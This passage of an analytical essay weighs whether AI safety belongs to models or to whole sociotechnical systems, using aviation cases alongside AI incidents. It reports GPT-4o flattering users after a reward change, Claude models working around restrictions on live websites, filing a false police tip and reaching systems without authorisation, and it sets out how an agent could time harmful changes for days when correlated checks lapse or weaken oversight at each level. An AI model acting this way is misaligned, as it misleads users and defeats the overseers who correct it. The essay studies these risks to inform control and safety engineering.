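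How well a model can detect misuse depends on how much context it has. An AI agent asked to research a victim, write a phishing email and build a fake login page has enough information to recognise the fraud. But a careful attacker could give each task to a different model, so giving models more context would stop mostly careless attackers.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They also make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They originally included nonconsensual sexual images, but a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person shown consented. They still think it is worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because that prevents much less legitimate use than blocking all emails would. So even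 when a model lacks the context to tell good uses from bad ones, restricting it can be the right choice.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the conditions of use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that work on models isn't useless, and O'Keefe discusses where people should intervene, which is a different question from what "safe" can describe.

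The premise is weakest for abilities that increase the danger in almost any setting. Google DeepMind's safety framework lists several, including a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself, and its ability to speed up AI research. McDermid and colleagues point out that speeding up AI research could contribute to all the other dangers on the list. But they still argue that context matters, because a model that could acquire resources might use them to make pictures of cats. This example shows that the ability doesn't always lead to harm, but a model with it may still be more dangerous than one without it.

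### No fixed context, or every context?

A model that anyone can use has no single context, which can be a reason to assess it more strictly. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. If one in ten million of them (an invented share) wanted to carry out a serious attack and had the means, that would be 70 people. The developer doesn't know who these people are, but would be unwise to assume there are none.

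Leveson's definition of a hazard assumes the worst surrounding conditions. For a widely available model, those conditions include a capable, malicious user, so her method supports treating some abilities as dangerous before anyone knows who will use them.

The idea has a practical use in arguments for releasing a model. McDermid and colleagues describe an "inability" argument, in which the developer tries to show that a model could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. This claim is about the model and needs no fixed context because it covers every realistic setting. It is hard to prove, and it depends on which settings count as realistic. For example, someone could wire Snover's hot dog detector to a bomb, but people would not blame the detector for the explosion.

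Comparisons between models can also make sense without a fixed context. The expected harm from a model is the harm per use in each context, multiplied by that context's share of all use and then added up. Suppose three models have these rates of harmful incidents per million uses (all figures invented):

| | Homework help | Medical advice | Total if 10% of use is medical | Total if 1% of use is medical |
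|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 50 | 5.9 | 1.49 |
| Model B | 2 | 20 | 3.8 | 2.18 |
| Model C | 0.5 | 10 | 1.45 | 0.595 |

Whether A or B is safer depends on how people use them, as Dobbe and Snover would expect. But C is safer than both in either use, so we can prefer it without knowing how common each use is. Real models may seldom be this easy to rank. A model that refuses all questions about drug doses might protect a teenager but endanger a patient whose nurse needs a quick answer.

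### What an engine's certificate covers

Aviation regulators also assess some components separately. In the United States and Europe, a new engine design needs its own type certificate, the regulator's approval of a design, before an airliner that uses it can carry passengers. The certificate comes with operating limits, such as maximum temperatures and shaft speeds.

Part 33, the US rules for aircraft engines, lists hazardous engine effects without referring to a particular aircraft. They include debris that breaks out of the engine at high energy, an uncontrolled fire, toxic fumes in the cabin's air supply, and an engine that the crew cannot shut down. The manufacturer must show that such effects are extremely unlikely. It can assume that the aircraft has the usual equipment and procedures, but it must state these assumptions.

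Engine certificates count against the view that only whole systems can be safe or unsafe. The burst fan on United 232 threw out the kind of debris that engine certification rules now list as a hazard, and an engineer can recognize that danger without knowing the airliner's route. But a certificate leaves a lot out. The 737 MAX's engines had one, but it couldn't have covered their effect on the airplane's handling, which depended on where Boeing mounted them.

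An engine certificate therefore supports the conditional claim that the engine will very rarely do certain specified things if it is operated within set limits and installed in a similar way. A developer could make the same kind of claim about an AI model, but describing a typical installation would be much harder. The automotive standard ISO 26262 allows engineers to analyse a component before they know where it will go. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor, because the engineers had to consider every arrangement, such as a motor at each wheel or motors only at the back. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor has places in a car.

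Snover himself also tells engineers to start with the component, by understanding a model's flaws before they design around them. He complains that models don't come with anything like a hard disk's specification sheet, and says the most important unsolved problem in the area is how to turn vague concerns about models into measurements. Engineers who took his advice would test models extensively, though they would not call the results "safety".

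He has a good reason for avoiding the word "safe". He thinks engineers are waiting for someone to give them a model labeled "safe" so that they can skip their own analysis. Boeing took a similar shortcut when it cited the record of an earlier version of MCAS on a military tanker. A label that stated its limits would help only if buyers read them.

### When the model is too weak to do much harm

Anthropic's *Risk Report* combines evidence about models with evidence about their surroundings. Part of it concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely. It also argues that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misalignment. These include monitoring, code review, restrictions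 on what models can access, and protection against theft of model weights.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions.

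If they are right, the risk was low mainly because of a fact about the component. Defenders of the whole-system view could reply that a model's capabilities are limited only relative to a setting. For example, its ability to act covertly depends partly on how closely anyone is watching. That is true, but a model that can't plan or carry out a complicated attack is less dangerous whether monitoring is good or poor.

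Inability is an odd basis for a component's safety. Airlines want engines that do their job better, whereas METR's reviewers were reassured by what the models could not yet do. An airplane too weak to take off will not fall out of the sky, but an airline could not use it.

Developers also lose such reassurance as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, this time with much more access to Anthropic's private data. But METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for such risks. Once a developer can no longer rely on a model's inability to cause catastrophe, it needs better evidence about the model's aims or the safeguards around it.

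### Who is responsible for such a wide system?

One objection to including culture and political forces in the system is that this spreads responsibility for safety so widely that nobody can be held accountable. Dobbe draws the boundary even wider, arguing that general-purpose AI is tied to the planet's infrastructure and supply chains. A developer whose model gave dangerous advice could blame the application, the user, the regulator or the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that responsibility for misuse becomes "extremely messy" once people stop looking for a technical fix in the model.

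Defining the system narrowly can also help people avoid responsibility. Sun and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition system from as many as three billion images. In response to privacy complaints, the company argued that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database of faces. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, a difference Sun and colleagues attribute mainly to privacy law.

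Regulators can also act on the wrong part of the system. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over OpenAI's use of personal data in training. It allowed the service to return after OpenAI told users more about how it handled their data. But the personal data might still have been embedded in the model, and telling users more could not remove it.

Courts can sometimes distinguish a model from the app built on it. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, an AI chat app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added drew out the obscene replies.

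Leveson answers the objection by advising analysts to include in the system only the parts of the world over which its designers have some control, and to treat the rest as surroundings. For example, an aircraft designer can't move a mountain but can install a terrain warning. By this rule, the system includes only the parts of society that someone doing the analysis can change.

The rule works best with one designer, but AI systems often have several. The company that trained the hospital's model can teach it to notice old test results, but speeding up the laboratory is up to the hospital, which can't retrain the model. Weidinger and Isaac divide evaluation along these lines, giving model developers the main responsibility for capabilities, application developers for human interaction, and governments and other outside groups for effects on society. Someone still needs to check for gaps,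 because each party may assume that another has dealt with the late results. Dobbe adds that companies should not leave this to ordinary users, who can't be expected to spot malfunctions that developers could have foreseen.

A company also partly chooses how much control it has over a model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can monitor how people use it and close accounts, but it gives up both powers if it publishes the weights for anyone to download. Leveson's rule, applied carelessly, would then make the company responsible for less because it had given up control. To avoid rewarding this, analysts should count the control the company had when it decided to publish.

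## What accidents involving AI show

The hospital with the late kidney result is invented, so it can't show how much a model's surroundings matter in practice. Real incidents are better evidence because we can examine what the model did, what surrounded it, and which change would have prevented the harm. Three are documented in detail: a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and a series of actions that Anthropic's Claude models took on real websites. An independent board investigated the Uber crash. The main accounts of the other two come from the companies that built the models. These companies know the most about what happened, but they also have reputations to protect.

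### Six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

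| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object, either standing still or moving along the next lane | No change |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first standing still, then moving along the next lane | No change |
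| 1.5 | An unknown object, standing still and partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, in the car's path | The software recognised an emergency but held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, in the car's path | An alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No new classification | The operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

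The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the record of where that object had been, so it kept treating her as a new object with no known direction or speed. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Because it never classified her as a pedestrian, it could not track her steadily as one, which was the only way it could have predicted her path.

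Uber had designed the one-second wait because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The wait applied when avoiding a collision would take harder braking than Uber allowed. During that second the software checked the hazard again, and the operator was supposed to take over, though nothing alerted her. Afterwards the car would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

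A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the wait before braking would not have been enough to prevent Herzberg's death. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres away from her and travelling at 43 mph. Uber limited how hard the car could brake (to 7 metres per second squared) and how quickly the braking could build up. If the car had started braking immediately within those limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph, a speed most pedestrians survive. To stop within the original limits, the car would have needed about 40 metres, so the software would have had to predict her path at least two seconds before impact.

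### The operator, the other brakes and the company

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's engineers switched it off whenever their own system was driving, because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result, but a British group, Thatcham Research, got broadly similar results with a dummy on a closed course.

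The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent about a third of the trip looking down and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

It also criticised Uber, whose self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, the division had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras in the cars faced the operators, but managers seldom watched the recordings. From those they did watch in the year before the crash, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules and dismissed nine of them. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company trained its operators to expect pedestrians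 crossing away from crosswalks, but its software was not designed to account for them.

Relying on one operator looks worse in light of research on how well people monitor machines. The NTSB writes that "humans are very poor at this task" and get worse at it as failures become rarer. A more reliable driving system could therefore have made the operator even less attentive. As with Leveson's stronger tank, improving one part of a system can weaken the protection that another part provides.

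### Which change would have saved Elaine Herzberg?

| Change | What it changes | Likely result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's software of September 2018 | The driving software | The car starts braking more than four seconds before impact and avoids her | Uber's simulation |
| Volvo's emergency braking left on | Other equipment in the car | The car probably avoids her | Volvo's simulation, track tests |
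| An operator watching the road | A person | The operator probably avoids her | Measurements of visibility and braking |
| A second operator | Staffing | Unknown | No direct test |
| A safety department, or a permit process in Arizona | The company or the state | Unknown | No direct test |

The evidence is strongest for the changes closest to the car. This is partly because anyone with the data can simulate the last six seconds with different software, while the effects of two years under different management can't be tested this way. Organisational changes might also have prevented other accidents, which wouldn't show up in a simulation of this one.

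Uber's new software would probably have saved Herzberg by itself, so in one sense the outcome depended on the component. But Uber wrote that version after it knew exactly what had gone wrong. Before the crash, it was a safety department's job to compare the operators' training with the software's assumptions and notice the gap, and the department needed the authority to keep the cars off the road until engineers closed it.

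### Five kinds of sociotechnical risk

Carl Macrae, who studies organisational risk at Nottingham University Business School, looked further into the company. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, analysed 48 documents about the crash and sorted what he found into five kinds of risk:

- *Structural* risks come from how the parts of a system depend on each other. Repeated errors in classifying Herzberg kept the software from predicting her path, which then left it too little time to brake.
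- *Organisational* risks come from how people manage and supervise the work, as when Uber left one operator alone with little checking.
- *Technological* risks come from what the equipment can and can't do, such as the software's loss of an object's history.
- *Epistemic* risks come from gaps in what people know. Uber's cars reportedly produced near misses faster than its staff could review them.
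- *Cultural* risks come from shared values and habits. Managers reportedly cared a great deal about the number of miles driven, and staff had no authority to halt testing.

Macrae mainly adds a motive to the official account. According to press reports he cites, Uber set a target in November 2017 of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later removed the car's emergency braking to reduce sudden manoeuvres. If that is right, the desire for a smooth ride helped shape the braking rule. But 23 of his 48 documents are press reports, often with anonymous sources, and he calls the framework provisional.

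The five kinds of risk also overlap a lot. Macrae lists the one-second wait under structural, organisational and technological risks, and the loss of the second operator under organisational, epistemic and cultural ones. So an entry under every heading doesn't mean the crash had five separate causes. *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* (Hayes and Skogstad, 2025) uses the same headings to sort ten experts' concerns about AI in aviation. That suggests the framework is a useful checklist, though one this broad would probably fit almost any technology.

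### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing it the following Monday. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), raises concerns about users' mental health, emotional reliance and risky behaviour, but does not estimate how many people were harmed.

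OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score the model's answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

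An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer gets 8 from the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If users' ratings count for 20 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. The two tie when users' ratings count for a third, so a modest change in the weighting can reverse what the model learns.

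The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured flattery. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good test results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

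The user trial was a weak check for the same reason as the hospital clinician's check. Training had pushed the model towards answers that users approve of, and the trial then measured user approval. The testers' doubts were more independent, so they probably deserved more weight than OpenAI gave them.

Of the three cases, this is the one where the model was most clearly the cause. The problem went away when OpenAI restored the old version, though the users, the app and the company stayed the same. This is almost the reverse of the two Lion Air flights, where the aircraft stayed the same and the crew changed. Changing the model's surroundings also helped a little. On the Sunday night, before withdrawing the new version, OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model.

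A defender of the sociotechnical view could blame OpenAI's launch process for releasing a bad model. OpenAI seems to agree, since it promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch even when the metrics look good. But the failure was in judging the model, and fixing that means testing models better. The case therefore gives little reason to move effort away from models.

### Claude on real websites

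In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, Anthropic described unintended actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

The incident that got the most attention happened on 18 July. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The false tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little of the detectives' time.

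Anyone who has a model carry out tasks on random live webpages should expect it to submit a form eventually. The simplest remedy was to use copies of websites, so that nothing the model did could reach the police. Anthropic later suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which removes the hazard whatever the model does. A better model might also have recognised that it shouldn't practise on a murder tip line. Better judgment in the model would protect more people, because customers use Claude on the live internet, where Anthropic can't replace every website with a copy.

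Anderson reports another incident, in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step. The model seems more clearly at fault in that case.

According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A faster review could not have prevented this tip, but it might have prevented later incidents of the same kind. The delay was a failure of the company's monitoring, and improving the model would not have shortened it.

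Anthropic had already disclosed more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfigured test environment, run by another organisation, had let the models reach the internet. Anthropic had also turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests. These details suggest a problem with the models' surroundings. The UK AI Security Institute then reported that another model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which it had deliberately been given internet access, so misconfiguration can't explain that incident.

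Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) adds that in one of the three tests, the model stopped after recognising that it had reached an account unrelated to the exercise. So these models can sometimes detect that they have gone too far, and developers might be able to train them to do so more reliably. Axios thought the models were still trying to complete their assigned tests, which is different from deliberately working against the people who oversee them.

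SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic found the three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but missed a separate batch. Anthropic came across that batch in August, while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it, dating from January. If we count each of the first three incidents as one transcript, they occurred about once in 47,000. At that rate, a developer who ran 1,000 tests would have about a 2 per cent chance of seeing one. Tests before release can miss behaviour this rare, so developers also need to monitor their models after release.

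### What 499 incidents add

Three cases can't show what is typical. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, took 499 incidents from two public databases and recorded which failures had contributed to each. Two researchers classified the incidents and settled their disagreements by discussion. They grouped the failures by the stage at which they arose:

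| Stage | Incidents | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | False statements presented as fact (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection or use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | Uses the developer had not foreseen (6) |

The counts for each stage add up to more than 499 because some incidents involved failures at several stages. About 60 per cent of incidents involved a problem in use. Most harmed people who were not using the AI, such as those whose faces appeared in fake pornography. Li and colleagues conclude that society should prioritise measures such as education, disclosure and careful regulation.

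The counts don't quite establish that conclusion, because the stage at which a failure arose isn't necessarily where people could most easily have prevented it. The researchers recorded the failure closest to the harm, which attributes more failures to users because they usually act last. If someone makes a fake nude image of a classmate, the incident counts as malicious use, even though the developer could have trained the model to refuse or decided not to publish its weights. Li and colleagues note that the tools they could identify behind such images were built on open-source models.

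In some of the incidents, a lawyer asks a chatbot for help and then submits the chatbot's false statements to a court. Li and colleagues say the harm required both the chatbot's error and the lawyer's failure to check it. As with engines and maintenance, advocates of either more accurate chatbots or more careful checking can therefore cite the same incident as support.

The databases also depend on what people report. Fake videos of politicians make news, while a failure inside a company may never become public unless the company discloses it, as Anthropic did. The databases record single events, so slow harms, such as the loss of skills, rarely appear in them. In many of the incidents somebody intended the harm, so they are not accidents in the airplane sense.

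### Do investigators find what they look for?

Critics rightly say that organisational explanations of accidents are prone to hindsight bias. Almost every company has deadlines, unclear responsibilities and warnings that nobody followed up, so an investigator who looks for these after an accident will find them. Macrae says he made his analysis "purposefully sensitive" to existing sociotechnical theories, so his results unsurprisingly fit them.

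To know whether lacking a safety department makes crashes more likely, we need to know what share of companies without a fatal crash also lack one. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of companies with a fatal crash had no safety department. This would be weak evidence if 80 per cent of the other companies also had none, but strong evidence if only 20 per cent did, although companies with safety departments might also differ in other ways. A study of one crash can't show how common such departments are among companies without one. Macrae cites a press report that other developers of self-driving cars normally let staff halt testing, which Uber did not. This is the right kind of comparison, but it rests on one report.

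Warnings given before an accident are harder to dismiss as hindsight. A few days before Herzberg died, an experienced Uber manager reportedly urged colleagues, "do not drive the cars more than is necessary". OpenAI's testers also had doubts before the launch. But we only hear about such warnings when something goes wrong. If testers feel uneasy about most updates, and most updates turn out fine, their unease before this launch was weaker evidence than it now seems.

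People who look for technical causes have the same problem, because experimental software always has faults and an investigator can usually find one that contributed. The fairest remedy is to ask whether changing each proposed cause, technical or organisational, would have prevented the harm, and what evidence supports the answer. This is often difficult to show for organisational causes because they are hard to simulate, so a strict investigator could undervalue them.

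### What would count against the framing

The AI component itself performed badly in all three cases. Uber's software misjudged Herzberg, GPT-4o flattered people, and Claude sent a false tip. The cases are therefore weak evidence that a component can work as specified in an unsafe system. That claim doesn't depend on them, though, because the landing at Warsaw already supports it.

GPT-4o's flattery counts against the view that people can judge safety only for a whole system in use. OpenAI could have measured the flattery by questioning the model alone, and a bad result would have been a good reason not to launch. The test would not have shown how much harm the flattery did, because that depended on who was using the model.

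The claim that effort should shift from models to institutions is the easiest to test, at least in principle. Several hospitals could try an older and a newer medication assistant, each with ordinary and with stricter checking. Suppose they counted these wrong doses per 10,000 orders (again invented):

| | Ordinary checking | Stricter checking |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20 | 15 |
| Newer model | 8 | 6 |

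Here the newer model prevents 12 errors, while stricter checking prevents only 5. If the two cost about the same, the hospitals should buy the better model first. Similar results across many uses of AI would be strong evidence against shifting effort to institutions, while the opposite pattern would support the shift. Rare disasters would be much harder to study this way, as they are in aviation.

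## When the component can act on the people and controls around it

The hospital comparison assumes that stricter checking catches a steady share of the assistant's mistakes. That is reasonable if the assistant simply makes mistakes, but less so if it can tell which wards check more strictly and behaves differently there, or if it writes the summaries that the checkers rely on.

An AI agent might be able to influence everyone whose job is to control it, because much of that job consists of reading text and running software, and the agent can write both. An airplane engine has no aims, and it can't persuade a mechanic to skip an inspection, rewrite its maintenance log or lobby the FAA. This is probably the most serious difference between an airplane's parts and an AI model, and people who know both fields disagree about how much of the analogy still holds.

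### Accidents and attacks

Engineers usually separate safety from security. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that safety work tries to stop a system from harming the world around it, while security work protects the system from people who want to damage or exploit it. Diplomats also negotiated nuclear safety and nuclear security separately.

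Safety engineers and security engineers also reason about risk differently. Accidental failures happen at fairly stable rates, so safety engineers can estimate those rates from past data. Attackers look for the weakest point and change their tactics when defenders fix it. A particular failure might happen by accident once in a million uses, but as Qi and colleagues point out, an attacker who can trigger it might do so every time. Security engineers therefore tend to plan for the worst case instead of estimating an average.

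An AI with aims of its own would be partly a safety problem and partly a security problem. Qi and colleagues list uncontrolled AI under safety because the harm would be to the outside world. But if the AI acted deliberately, engineers would need to apply security's worst-case methods to a part of their own system instead of an intruder. Leveson's definition of a hazard assumes the worst surrounding conditions, but it doesn't assume that a component is looking for them.

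### Where are the levels in a neural network?

Some alignment researchers admire Leveson's theory but doubt that it helps with their own problem. One argued in 2020 that systems theory suits things with several levels, such as an airline, where managers set limits for crews and crews set limits for machines, but that a neural network is more unitary. Neural networks do have some internal structure (an image classifier's lower layers detect edges and its higher ones detect dogs' faces), but researchers had no good language for describing such levels in an advanced AI and no way to control the middle ones.

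Under this argument, the theory still has a role in AI governance, where the levels consist of people and institutions. Alignment research would supply a component that those institutions could build on. If an AI reliably tries to do what its operator wants, a rule that binds the operator also constrains the AI.

Kroll and colleagues would answer that a large model only looks like a single component. That's true, but knowing it gives an engineer few places to install a control.

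STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, doesn't require analysts to divide a component into levels. They treat a pilot as one controller, without a theory of his brain, and work out what he must not do and what he needs to know. They could do the same for an AI. But they can normally count on the pilot wanting to land, and they can't assume that an AI shares their goals. STPA can help them specify limits that an AI agent must respect, but it can't produce a model that respects them. Barrett and colleagues, who used STPA to study loss of control, say that their framework does not try to address alignment. They call its use for AI with general human-level or greater abilities an open question, on which there can't yet be any evidence.

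### The employee with access

Redwood Research works on AI control, the design of safeguards that should hold even if a model is trying to get around them. Its *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover prevention* compares this problem with several others and rates safety engineering as a weaker match than many people assume. The closest match it identifies is a company's defence against its own employees.

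A bank has to give its tellers access to customers' accounts, although a few tellers may steal. It decides how much access each one gets, and every restriction slows honest work. An AI developer faces the same trade-off with an agent that writes code. Insiders also have a strong reason to avoid discovery because they would lose their access, whereas an outsider can often return under another name.

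In some ways an AI is easier to guard against than a teller, because the developer can watch everything it does at work, test it in staged situations, and retrain it when procedures change. But the developer knows less about its motives. Copies of a model are also likely to resemble each other, so if one is working against the company, the others may be too, whereas it is very unlikely that 90 per cent of a company's employees are spies. Review by a random colleague, which works well when spies are rare, therefore achieves little if the colleague is another copy of the same model.

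Redwood Research gives two reasons for ranking safety engineering lower. It says that safety engineering "mostly isn't adversarial", and that its problems come from unexpected interactions among many well-understood parts, while an AI deployment has far fewer parts and people understand them much less. The second reason seems weaker, because the company around the model is complicated even though the model may be one opaque part. One of the serious incidents at Anthropic began with an ordinary interaction problem, a misconfigured test environment that another organisation ran. Carlucci and colleagues needed 21 rows to list the control relationships in a simplified AI company.

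Replacing the airplane analogy with the bank analogy also has a drawback, which Redwood Research acknowledges. Safety engineers have the most methodical ways of arguing that a system is very unlikely to fail, while companies mostly judge their defences against insiders by checklists, common sense and exercises in which staff play the attacker. Critics of the insider comparison worry that it could excuse developers from showing that a risk is acceptably low. In one online discussion, an alignment researcher guessed that a developer might be able to argue that the risk from very powerful but opaque AI was as low as 1 to 5 per cent, and called that level horrifying. Others replied that the purpose of alignment research is to make AI that nobody has to treat as an opponent, and that the usual engineering arguments would then apply again.

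### Influence on every level of control

A third group keeps Leveson's framework and adds to it. An essay from 2026 argues that a capable AI could act back on any level of her control structure, whether someone directed it to or it was pursuing aims of its own. Analysts can therefore go through the levels and ask how an AI might weaken each one's ability to observe, understand, decide or act:

- Developers observe an agent mainly through records of its activity, so they depend on those records being complete and true.
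- Managers learn about problems from their staff. As AI does more of the research, fewer people are in a position to notice trouble or object to it.
- Regulators may have too few experts to understand what companies tell them, and AI could add to the lobbying they already face.
- The public can only put pressure on companies while it has the economic and political power to do so.

Weakening one level can make the next easier to weaken. Loss of control would then resemble the gradual drift towards danger that preceded the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster more than a sudden escape, though the AI itself might be driving the drift. AI could also strengthen these levels, for example by helping regulators keep up or investigators trace what an agent did.

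This version seems the most useful of the three because it helps people decide where to look. Carlucci and colleagues found a likely place, although they weren't looking for hostile AI in particular. The public documents they studied described controls on what an agent may access and which commands it may run, but named nobody responsible for writing the policies those controls enforce. A busy company might ask an agent to draft those policies, and the agent would then help set its own limits.

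### Three checks that each miss one case in ten

Suppose an AI company uses three checks on the code its agents write: an automatic monitor, a human reviewer and a later audit. Each misses one harmful change in ten. (The figures in this example are invented.) If the checks fail independently, the chance that all three miss a harmful change is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

Now suppose that the quality of all three depends on how busy the company is. On one day in ten, just before a launch, each check misses 91 per cent of harmful changes. On the other nine days, each misses only 1 per cent. The average is still one in ten, because 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.1. But the share that gets past all three is very different:

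| | Harmful changes that all three checks miss |
|---|---|
| The checks fail independently | 0.1% |
| The checks fail together on busy days, and harmful changes come on random days | 7.5% |
| The checks fail together on busy days, and the agent makes harmful changes only on those days | 75% |

The increase from 0.1 to 7.5 per cent comes from the same problem as running three hydraulic lines past one engine, and it can happen without bad intentions. The increase from 7.5 to 75 per cent comes entirely from the agent's choice of moment, which an engine can't make, since the checks are identical in both cases. If the company tested each check separately on random days, it would record a miss rate of 10 per cent in all three situations and might conclude that it was in the safest one.

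The example understates the protection the checks provide in one respect, because a harmful project may need many steps and being noticed once could end it. If it took ten separate changes, all on busy days, the chance that all of them would pass the checks would be about 0.75 to the power of ten, or 6 per cent. But this calculation assumes that the ten steps are independent, and the same kind of assumption caused the problem described above.

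If the company kept its checks equally good every day and made sure they failed for unrelated reasons, the agent would gain nothing by waiting, and the figure would go back to one in a thousand. Improving the staffing before launches is the sort of change a system safety engineer would propose.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a more extreme version of the optimistic calculation, in which, if five independent techniques each fail one time in a hundred, all five fail together once in ten billion. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also recommends several independent layers of defence, including some outside the model, but describes such methods as unlikely to be enough by themselves.

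Independence is especially hard to achieve when AI checks AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers a company that uses similar models to write, defend and test its software. The models share blind spots, so the first may introduce a flaw that the second misses and the third never tests for. The paper cites evidence from many pairs of models that more capable models make more similar errors, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. More capable models could therefore strengthen each check but leave the combination weaker than it appears.

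### A locked door over the Alps

Defenders of the airplane analogy can reply that aviation has hostile people too. Airports screen passengers, and airlines lock cockpit doors. STPA's security version, STPA-Sec, starts with the same losses, hazards and control structure but adds deliberate acts to the scenarios. Its developers argue that people who start with a list of possible attackers are overwhelmed by it, and should start with the losses they can't accept. For example, a hospital has to stop a patient getting the wrong dose whether a tired clinician or a saboteur is responsible.

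The Germanwings crash shows both the strength and the limits of this reply. On 24 March 2015, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The *Final Report* (2016) of the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, concludes that the co-pilot crashed the aircraft deliberately. He waited until the captain had left the cockpit, then put the aircraft into a descent and kept the cockpit door locked. Air traffic controllers called the flight eleven times without an answer.

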